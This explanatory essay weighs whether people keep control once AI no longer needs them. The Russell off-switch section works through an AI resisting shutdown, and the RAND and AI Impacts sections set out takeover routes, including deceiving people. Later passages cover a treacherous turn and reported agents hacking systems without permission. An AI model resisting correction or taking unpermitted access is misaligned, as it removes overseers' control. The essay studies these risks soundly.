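In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo's proof compares an economy with no automation to one with complete automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could still lose from further automation. Restrepo also assumes that people earn the value of what they add to production. The owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to change that, which is the kind of spillover from the economy into politics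 that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power will keep growing so fast. For ordinary processors, the yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The chips that AI runs on have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Slower growth would delay Restrepo's outcome, perhaps for a very long time. If computing power stopped growing, labour's share needn't fall to zero.

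### Whether votes, property and law would protect people

Many people already have rights without being economically useful. Pensioners, for example, no longer work, but they can vote, own houses and sue the government. Perhaps everyone could live like this. Even Drago and Laine think that politics may be among the areas least affected by AI, because politicians make the rules and most people probably want their politicians to be human.

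Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while ministers increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, until voters had little effect on what the government did. A government would also have less to lose by taking rights away from people whose work and taxes it no longer needed. The example of pensioners doesn't settle whether people who don't work would keep their rights, since pensioners live among working people who expect to draw pensions one day.

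Drago and Laine admit that institutions have a lot of inertia, but they think incentives outweigh it in the long run. One of their examples comes from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. But changes like this took a long time, and a democracy that saw one coming could use that time to protect its citizens. The example shows that weapons and work affect who has power, but it does not show that voters are unable to respond.

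If everyone owned shares in AI companies, labour's share of income could fall to zero without making anyone poor, but ownership might not protect people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Drago and Laine fear instead that whoever owns capital when AI replaces labour will keep their advantage forever, because money will buy all the talent they need. These predictions conflict, but most people own little capital and would lose influence under either. A central question for those who think people can stay in charge without being needed is whether wider ownership could prevent this loss.

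### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. In his view, both include the feedback that makes matters worse but ignore the feedback that would slow the process down, and so treat technology as driving history and people as onlookers.

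He starts from the fact that people act on what they believe will happen. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Beliefs about AI could likewise lead people to organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so the outcome needn't be the same in the European Union, China and the United States. Even AI companions could divide people, as some become attached to them and others resent being managed by machines.

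Jedlička therefore expects many possible futures, including violent ones, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a steady displacement. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to change how AI develops. This could happen before such AI exists, so a prediction that machines will displace people might lead people to prevent it.

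This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues don't quite do so, since they say intervention is still possible and spend a whole section on how to do it. They also briefly consider revolt, but expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress it.

Jedlička shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would win. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. Timing matters because some kinds of resistance depend on people still being needed. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts, but a strike by people whom machines had already replaced would achieve much less.

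### Those who welcome being replaced

Some people expect machines to replace humanity and don't think this would be a tragedy. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described such a future in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people already pass on much of what matters about them through culture instead of genes, and that machines could carry this inheritance further than human bodies can. He called these machines the children of our minds. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while, but the machines would eventually go their own way, as children do, and humanity would fade like an ageing parent. He thought little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also thought some people might copy their minds into machines and go with them.

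Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk in 2023 called *AI Succession*. He thinks people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no government or shared view controls the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He says the successors could include people who have enhanced themselves with AI. He believes people can choose whether to see these successors as their offspring and could be proud of having created them.

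One reply is that the successors might not experience anything. Bostrom imagined a civilisation that keeps growing richer and more advanced after competition has eliminated consciousness, and called it a "Disneyland with no children". Parents can be glad that their children will outlive them because the children will have lives of their own. If the machines were highly productive but felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy what humanity had passed on. The reply is much weaker if machines can be conscious, which nobody yet knows how to establish. But the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would favour cheap and capable machines whether or not they were conscious.

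## The view that machines will go on needing people

Moravec and Sutton both expect machines to eventually manage without people. Many others doubt this, or at least doubt that it will happen soon. Some point out that people supply everything AI runs on. Others say that people control the physical world, that machines would keep people as insurance against disasters, or that people are too useful to get rid of. These needs could end at different times. For example, a machine economy that made its own chips might not need human engineers but still need people in case of a catastrophe.

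### What people supply to AI

In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, who worked at Google and at universities in Montreal, disagreed that year in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that AI needs people much as people need the plants that produce oxygen, because AI systems can't maintain themselves and people provide their energy, raw materials, chips and cables. In their view, a superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity.

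The essay draws on ecology, where one species usually drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment. Richards and colleagues think that AI does none of these today, since people give AI its resources, AI can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. They also deny that clever species naturally wipe out less clever ones. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them cleverer than plants. They therefore expect people and AI to develop a relationship that benefits both, which biologists call mutualism.

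The Devonian example also counts against this conclusion. Plants changed the atmosphere without any intent to harm, and a growing machine economy might ruin the environment for people in the same way. People can't live without plants but still clear forests to grow the few species they find most useful, so being needed as plants are needed isn't very reassuring either. The online essay *The AI Apocalypse Myth* also describes AI and people as symbiotic, but one commenter replied that people depend on animals too, and keep huge numbers of them as livestock.

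Ecology may be more useful for measuring risk than for supplying comparisons. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three risk indicators from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

Richards and colleagues accept that their argument would fail if machines ran the whole supply chain, including mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and cable laying. A superintelligence might then decide that it no longer needed people and kill them. They think such automation is a long way off because robotics develops much more slowly than software, which anyone can copy almost instantly. They also think people could notice the danger and intervene at each major step towards full automation.

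A checkpoint helps only if people are willing to stop there. An automated mine looks like an ordinary investment, and a company that refused to build one might lose business to a competitor that did. The essay says that people should do everything they could to stop governments from building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't say which step in automating the economy would go too far. It also considers whether AI might manipulate people into building power plants for it, and recommends teaching people to recognise manipulation, as employers teach staff to recognise phishing emails. But a company that expects to make money from a power plant doesn't need to be manipulated into building it.

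### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. A blog post from AI Impacts replies that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. Power stations would break down without people to run them and make spare parts. The processors that AI runs on last only about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each stage depends on a few companies, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

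A superintelligence might be able to work all this out for itself, but the post argues that it would be risking its future on untested skills until it had run the supply chain. Robot hands wouldn't be enough, because most people have working hands but can't make a processor.

If the system practised first, people would probably notice, because a machine running its own chip factory is much easier to detect than one lying about its goals. The system could instead try to persuade or force skilled workers to carry on, but it would need specialists all over the world to cooperate, so it couldn't just pick a few gullible people.

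The post also considers a system that doesn't care whether it survives. Such a system probably has no long-term goals, so it would have less reason to seize power. But some people commit murder-suicide, and the post doesn't rule out that a machine might do the equivalent.

This is a good argument against a sudden massacre by anything like today's AI, but it is weaker against a system that plans ahead. One reader complained that the post overlooks partial solutions a system trying to survive would look for. The system wouldn't need a chip factory on the first day. If everyone died, most demand for electricity would disappear, and the system could take parts from millions of abandoned computers. It would then have several years, until its processors wore out, to get a factory working. That might still be far too little time, but a system that expected its developers to delete it next month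 might take the gamble anyway.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, another online essay, says the preparations would require robots to build more robots until their economy was about as big as the whole world's, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Its guess is that this might take around a year, and it says that hiding the work could be difficult. Secrecy matters less if people are building the robots, as they do in *AI 2027*.

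### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their hypothesis, which they tried to disprove, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

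The team worked out what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, three dangers that people often call existential. They didn't ask whether AI would want to. They counted only complete extinction, since even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that causing human extinction would be "immensely challenging" but not impossible. None of the three scenarios the researchers considered could kill everyone by accident. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but couldn't rule out a pandemic. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls the climate scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team wasn't sure what AI would contribute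 to it.

The study concludes that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice the plan
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer says that a system lacking any of the four would fail. It would need to survive without human maintainers because isolated communities would outlive the first disaster, and the system would have to keep running until it had reached them. By then, according to the report, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". This argument goes further than the one in the AI Impacts post, because even a system with no goal of preserving itself would stop running before it had reached everyone.

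Vermeer doesn't think this makes AI safe. He thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people care a lot about its benefits, but he supports investment in safety research.

Critics reply that conquerors seldom kill everyone they conquer. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940, a day after bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, with nearly all of its nine million people still alive. An AI system that had taken control could keep people working until robots could replace them. People might therefore lose control long before the system could survive without people to maintain it.

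This doesn't refute RAND's finding, because the study covered only extinction. The critics also assume that a system could take control before it had factories or robots of its own, which some sceptics doubt.

### Control of the physical world

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, accepts in a 2023 article for Slate that computers may come to outperform people at intellectual work, including designing better AI. He doubts this would let them rule the world, because ruling also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of these.

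Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a powerful new weapon, but he couldn't build one alone. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. Building the bomb took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use it. An AI system that invented a new weapon would also need a lot of help, and might not control the weapon afterwards.

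Lee also imagines sending a modern person back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. Even an expert on guns would starve or be killed by the Neanderthals long before making a gun. Human intelligence has brought power mainly through large societies, which a lone genius doesn't have.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a system might get round its need for people with microscopic robots that build things atom by atom. Lee replies that a major scientific review concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict whether such machines were feasible, and that he knows of no meaningful progress since. The nearest existing technology is the computer chip, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. If such robots are possible, building the first ones would probably take a similar effort, which would be hard to keep secret.

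He also doubts that an AI could talk people into helping it. People trust old friends more than strangers and find in-person conversations more persuasive than emails. An AI might trick some people into sending it money, but it would need accomplices who kept its secrets from their families for months or years.

The atomic bomb is a less comforting example than Lee suggests. Most people who worked on it did so because it was their job, and didn't know what they were building. Only a small number at the top needed to understand the plan. An AI system with money could hire people in the same way without winning their loyalty. Some of its accomplices might be other AI systems. Hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, though they did only computer work.

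The Neanderthal story depends on the traveller being alone in a hostile camp, but companies would build a superintelligence, give it work and run many copies of it. Neanderthals also died out after modern humans spread through Europe, although scientists disagree about why.

Lee's practical advice, which doesn't depend on these comparisons, is to worry less about giving an all-powerful AI the right goals and more about keeping control of the physical world. This approach, which he calls "physicalism", includes protecting power plants and factories from hackers and being cautious about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones, which a rogue AI could use. Unlike Richards and colleagues, Lee doesn't rely on machines wanting to preserve people. But his approach protects people only as long as they stay cautious with machines that are profitable or useful in war.

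### People as insurance against a solar storm

Even machines that ran every factory might have reason to keep people for emergencies. An article on the website Techno-Science compares AI on Earth to an astronaut in space. Both depend on a life-support system, which for AI includes power plants, cooling and chip factories. Robots could run these, but the robots would need chips from the same factories. If the whole system stopped at once, no machine would be left to restart it.

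The article gives the example of a solar storm. In September 1859 the Carrington Event, the largest known storm of this kind, disrupted telegraph networks. A similar storm today might bring down power grids around the world. People would lose electricity, but they could still grow food, make tools and gradually rebuild the machines. The article argues that even an AI with no moral concern for people would therefore have a reason to preserve them, as a kind of life insurance.

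It cites Riley and Love's 2017 study, *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, which puts the chance of another such storm at between 3% and 10.3% a decade, and says that over several centuries the probability is "close to 100%". Riley and Love used two statistical distributions. A power law, which makes extreme storms relatively common, gave 10.3%, while a lognormal distribution gave 3.0%. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.9% to 18.7% and 0.6% to 9.0% respectively. Riley and Love add that the estimates may be upper limits if the sun is entering a quieter period.

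Other estimates differ even more. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* cites Kataoka's estimate of 4% to 6% a decade, which uses the number of sunspots. In *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (2019), Moriña, Serra and colleagues modelled the waiting times between storms from 1957 to 2017 and got 0.92%, with a range of 0.46% to 1.88%.

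If the chance of a storm is *p* in every decade, the chance of at least one in 300 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. The estimates then give these results:

| Method | Chance in a decade | Chance in 300 years | Chance in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10.3% | 96% | over 99% |
| Sunspots | 4% to 6% | 71% to 84% | 98% to over 99% |
| Lognormal | 3.0% | 60% | 95% |
| Waiting times | 0.92% | 24% | 60% |

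The figure of "close to 100%" for a few centuries therefore holds only if the highest estimate is right. That estimate assumes a power law, but Open Philanthropy's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* found that the data fit a distribution with a much thinner tail, in which extreme storms are rarer. The last row of the table is also a little too high, because in Moriña and colleagues' model the chance of a great storm falls as more time passes since the last one. Still, a machine civilisation that planned to last thousands of years would have to expect a great storm eventually.

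A severe solar storm might not stop every machine, though. Moriña and colleagues report that the 1859 storm left some telegraph stations unusable for several hours, with no evidence of any effect on the economy. A storm in March 1989 brought down Quebec's power grid and cut off six million people, but most of the world kept its electricity. Another, in July 2000, did no damage on the ground. The world now relies on electricity far more than it did in 1859, so a repeat of that storm could be much worse, but these examples don't show that it would stop every machine.

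Machines could also prepare for disasters without keeping people as a backup. On the ground, solar storms do most of their damage by driving electric currents through long power lines. Spare robots, chips and generators that weren't connected to the grid would have a good chance of surviving, especially in shielded stores. A machine civilisation that ran its own chip factories could build many such stores, and the spares, unlike people, wouldn't need food. People would be more useful in a disaster that nobody had foreseen, such as one caused by a hidden flaw in every robot, because they would be unlikely to fail for the same reason.

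Even then, the machines might not keep many people. If a few thousand could revive the species, as Vermeer says, an AI could preserve humanity by keeping fewer than one in a million of those alive today. But a few thousand farmers couldn't restart a chip industry. For a quick recovery, the machines would need a much larger population that still taught and practised engineering, though Techno-Science doesn't estimate how large.

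The survivors would also have to want the machines back. People who had lived under machine rule might like living without the machines and leave the power off. An AI that relied on them would have some reason to treat them well, or to keep them from learning what life was like without it.

### Keeping the planet cool

James Lovelock thought machines would need the whole living world. The British scientist had developed the idea of Gaia, a self-regulating system in which life helps keep the Earth habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that intelligent machines, which he called cyborgs, would soon design and build themselves. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from the book, Lovelock (2020) says people needn't fear them because the cyborgs will need people and other organisms to keep the Earth cool.

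The NZ Herald reports how James Lovelock thought life keeps the Earth cool. On a hot day, a conifer is cooler than a slate roof because it evaporates water, and marine life similarly helps to cool the oceans. Plants and other organisms also remove carbon dioxide from the air. The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from his book, adds that the planet needs a margin of safety. If an asteroid or a volcano destroyed much of its life, the survivors might be unable to restore the system, and the Earth could become too hot for any life.

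If machines need living things to keep the planet cool, they have a reason to protect forests and plankton, but people do very little of the cooling. Lovelock partly concedes this in *James Lovelock*, a Science Focus interview, where he says that people contribute more through intelligence than through metabolism. Machines far more intelligent than people wouldn't need that contribution for long.

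*Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports that Lovelock thought neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures above about 50°C, but that cyborgs might cool the planet by covering large areas with mirrors. The temperature limit is doubtful for machines, since computer chips often run hotter than that, although hot air makes them harder to cool. Lovelock said cyborgs would need the living world "initially at least", but later they might replace plants with electronic equivalents, and oxygen levels would fall. He expected that "organic Gaia will probably die", and didn't think the cyborgs would grieve for people.

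### People as cheap servants

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist and philosopher Gregory Stock imagines a superintelligence that considers making people its servants. It would want them to build power plants, make advanced chips, mine rare earths and connect AI to everything, and to think that all this was their own idea. Stock points out that people already do these things, often neglecting their families to do them. They are also cheap, so he sees no reason for a superintelligence to get rid of them.

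He adds that machines have little reason to fight over the Earth. Water and damp air are bad for electronics, and he thinks a superintelligence would prefer the cold vacuum of space. Earth offers it little besides people and the materials they mine. But those materials could give it a reason to take over the mines once robots could work them.

Using people as servants saves money only while the alternatives cost more. Restrepo's model implies that a worker is worth no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If that cost falls below the cost of feeding and housing a person, using people no longer saves money. Stock assumes that mining is too messy for robots, but that could change as robots improve.

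Stock himself describes how a superintelligence that had tired of people could get rid of them, though he doesn't expect it to happen. It would wait a hundred years, a short time for a machine. Meanwhile, people would build robots to run the factories, train them to do everything that people now do, and come to rely on AI for food, housing, travel and advice. Then the superintelligence would switch itself off without warning, and the world would go dark.

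## The view that people can stay in charge without being needed

Stock and Lovelock both looked for something that machines would need from people. Other researchers think people could stay in charge of machines that no longer needed them, as long as the machines' design, the law or ownership kept people in control. Parents, for example, look after babies who do nothing useful for them, and company owners give orders to engineers who are cleverer than they are.

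### What protects infants and pensioners

A newborn does no work and can't threaten anyone, yet most parents will get up several times a night to feed one. Parents evolved strong feelings for their children because those without such feelings left fewer descendants. Relatives and neighbours disapprove of neglect, and courts can take a child away from cruel parents. Babies also grow up to be workers and taxpayers, so a government has reason to protect them when their parents don't.

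Pensioners rely more on votes, property and the support of younger people, who expect to draw pensions one day and often care about their parents.

Very little of this would apply to machines automatically. A machine has no evolved affection for people, won't draw a pension, and couldn't expect people to become useful later, as babies do. Voting and property rights would still protect people if somebody enforced them, but today the enforcers are police officers and judges who have parents and pensions. Engineers would have to build the affection into machines, and governments would have to write rules that still worked when the strongest party was a machine.

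Babies and pensioners also differ in how much control they have. A pensioner can sue a bank or help vote out a government, while a baby gets fed but decides almost nothing.

### LeCun: people set the goals

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expects machines to match people in every field eventually. But in a 2024 interview with TIME, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterous". He said AI systems, however smart, "will be subservient to us" because people set their goals.

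LeCun argues that wanting to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. The smartest people seldom run countries, and many don't want to be anyone's boss. He thinks humans seek influence because they evolved in groups with hierarchies, whereas orangutans, which don't live in such groups, have no use for it. A machine would want to dominate only if somebody built that goal into it, and nobody would buy such a machine. If a criminal built one anyway, smarter and better-behaved machines would stop it, as police stop criminals.

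He has since compared future AI systems to a staff of research assistants. Speaking to Google's James Manyika, he said that even if these systems solve problems better than people do, "we will still be their boss" (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). Professors often supervise students who are cleverer than they are. But a professor's authority comes from a university that pays the student and awards the degree, and the student can't take over the university. LeCun himself also notes that PhD students, unlike these systems, are supposed to become independent eventually.

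The orangutan example doesn't rebut the argument about instrumental goals, since a machine could resist a shutdown without any drive to dominate. LeCun's proposed design, which he calls objective-driven AI, does address that argument. The system predicts the result of each possible action, then searches for a plan that achieves the goal people have given it without breaking certain built-in rules. The Decoder lists subservience to humans and empathy among these rules, along with simpler ones such as not running people over. Engineers can test the simpler rules fairly easily, for example by checking where a car goes. Subservience is much harder to define, since people give conflicting orders and often leave out what they care about.

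LeCun doesn't claim that today's chatbots work this way. He told Manyika that a pure language model doesn't search for a plan, and that its developers can't train it for every question, so it sometimes fails badly on unusual ones. He thinks the machines he has in mind still need a few conceptual breakthroughs. His reassurance therefore applies to a kind of machine that nobody has fully worked out, rather than the kind companies are selling.

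### Russell: a machine that isn't sure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to give a powerful machine a fixed goal. People can't write down everything they care about, so the goal will be partly wrong, and a machine that is certain of it will treat any correction as interference. A machine told to fetch coffee would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off because, as he puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) quotes his conclusion that such a machine "will defer to human control actions".

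Russell and three co-authors turned this idea into a simple game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which means disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing the person in charge. It can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but only she knows how good the action would be.

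Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it waits, and she never makes a mistake, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is better by 2, even though the robot is 90% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The person's decision is valuable because it gives the robot information. If lightning switched the robot off, that would not show whether the action was good, so the robot would have every reason to protect itself from lightning.

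Now suppose she judges wrongly one time in five. She allows the good action only 80% of the time and lets the bad one through 20% of the time:

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 6.8

This is less than 7, so the robot acts without waiting for her. Most of the loss comes from the good actions she stops (1.8) rather than the harmful ones she allows (0.4). The robot would wait for her if she were wrong less than about 18% of the time.

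That limit depends on how confident the robot is. The table uses the same payoffs and varies only the probability that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs one time in five | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
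| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure will wait only for someone who is right at least 98% of the time, and a robot that is completely sure won't wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if people are fallible, a robot has no reason to leave its off switch alone unless it is uncertain.

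### Confident machines and fallible people

If the robot's probabilities are correct, the person is better off when it ignores her, since she gets 7 on average instead of 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good, but the real chance is 70%. It acts without waiting, and the person gets 1 on average. If it had waited for her decision, she would have got 4.4, even though she is wrong one time in five. She might not be able to tell this robot from one whose confidence was justified, because both would ignore her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar objection by the researcher Ryan Carey, who found that a machine with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality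 can resist correction even if its designers followed Russell's approach.

Russell and his co-authors reply partly that people don't make mistakes at random. In their model, a person errs mostly when little is at stake. If she wrongly stops the action worth +10 one time in five, their formula implies that she will wrongly allow the one worth −20 only one time in seventeen. Waiting is then worth about 7.08, just enough for the robot to leave the switch alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other beliefs and patterns of human error. The pattern of error matters because real supervisors may err most on complicated decisions, which are often the important ones.

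Their other reply is that designers should make a machine exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. An overconfident machine is hard to correct, and an underconfident one isn't much use. This is good advice, but a company might prefer to sell a robot that asks less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants gives it more reason to wait but makes it less valuable to the customer, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

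The robot would also become more certain as it learned, so its reason to wait would fade. That does no harm if it has learned people's preferences correctly and knows everything relevant that they know. In the game, the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might first disable the switch, then gather the information and decide what to do.

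People who fear a takeover have a more basic objection. The game assumes a robot that wants what is best for the person, and they doubt that anyone knows how to build one. A machine that wanted something else could be very unsure about the person's preferences and still have no reason to wait. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a set of built-in values, including keeping the off switch working, and proves that they guarantee deference in a version of the game where people and machines see different things. Engineers would still have to build those values into a real system and check that they were there.

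### Narayanan and Kapoor: keeping capability apart from power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely less than LeCun and Russell on the goals built into a machine and more on what people allow it to do. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades, because companies, laws and habits change much more slowly than software.

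Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. An AI that could run a bank well has no power over the bank until somebody gives it access to the accounts. They therefore want people to control that step, through methods such as audits, monitoring, strict limits on what each system may access, and automatic cut-offs that stop a system when it behaves strangely. Many of these methods come from engineering and computer security. People can control machines far stronger than themselves, such as cranes, without making the machines care about them.

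Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, much as factory workers went from doing heavy work to minding machines. The AI systems might be able to run without these supervisors, but people would keep the jobs because laws, insurers and customers required a person to be responsible.

People who hold this view also have an answer to Bostrom's treacherous turn. They argue that nobody hands important decisions to an untested system, so an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks first. This would catch incompetent systems and many misaligned ones. It would work less well against a system that behaved well in order to be trusted with important decisions, which is the case Bostrom had in mind.

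They also argue that badly controlled products fail in the market. Self-driving cars offer some evidence for this. In 2023 California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. But the harm to the pedestrian was obvious, whereas customers might not notice for years that an AI system was exceeding its permissions.

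Events in 2026 challenge the distinction between capability and power. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had hacked into other systems. Nobody had decided to give the agents that access. A system that is good at hacking can turn its capability into power without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these were security failures, which companies can fix and prepare for, and that breaking into a computer gives an agent far less power than running a country would.

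They don't claim that their view covers every possible AI. In late 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team published a list of points on which they agreed, including that a much stronger, fully general AI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the two groups' disagreement is therefore about how soon such a system could arrive and how quickly people would adopt it.

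In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that people deliberately make themselves necessary by building AI that does research with them instead of replacing them. They argue that this would be both safer and faster. If it is faster, companies have a reason to do it. But Weston and Foerster expect the result to be a superintelligence that can improve itself, and by then keeping people involved might only slow it down.

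### Law and ownership

The economist Robin Hanson doesn't think machines have to share people's values. In a 2009 argument summarised by Mohseni, Hanson says that a law all parties accept matters most, and that people could live on retirement income from what they own.

Machines might respect people's property for selfish reasons. If there were many machines with different goals, they would need courts to settle disputes among themselves. A machine that helped to rob people might worry that a stronger machine would rob it next. Human societies work partly like this, which is one reason nobody seizes pensioners' savings, even though pensioners could do little to resist.

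But a legal system can protect some groups and exclude others. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples. Machines could likewise agree on a law that left people out. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once governments no longer needed people, even existing laws would stop serving them. Mohseni adds that any law still protecting people would depend on whoever enforced it.

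As long as machines obeyed the law, equal shares in AI companies could make everyone rich, even if labour's share of income had shrunk almost to nothing, as in Restrepo's model. Whether people would also be in charge depends on what rights come with the shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. Most other shareholders receive dividends but have almost no say. A national fund like Norway's gives citizens a say only through their government. To stay in charge, people would need enough votes to replace the managers of AI companies, and would have to understand enough of what the machines were doing to know when to use those votes.

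### Hinton: machines that care like a parent

Hinton told reporters in August 2026 that he doubts people can keep control of superintelligent machines by outthinking them. A year earlier, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he had proposed giving such machines something like a mother's instincts. He argued that any smart AI agent will quickly develop the goals of staying alive and getting more control, so developers should make it care about people instead of trying to dominate it (Fortune, 2025). The only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby.

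At a later conference in Toronto, he said that machines should care more about people than about themselves, and that only caring machines could protect people from rogue ones (BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*). In October 2026 he considered what would happen if a machine could rewrite its own code. A mother whose baby is crying might wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (2026) reports his view that developers should build machines that likewise wouldn't want to lose their care for people.

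LeCun called this a simplified version of his own design, which has rules of subservience and empathy. But LeCun wants people to be the boss, while Hinton says people should stop thinking of AI as an assistant, because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie quotes him. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but it can't overrule her about what is good for it. Even if the machines that looked after people were kind, people would have lost control if they could no longer correct or stop them.

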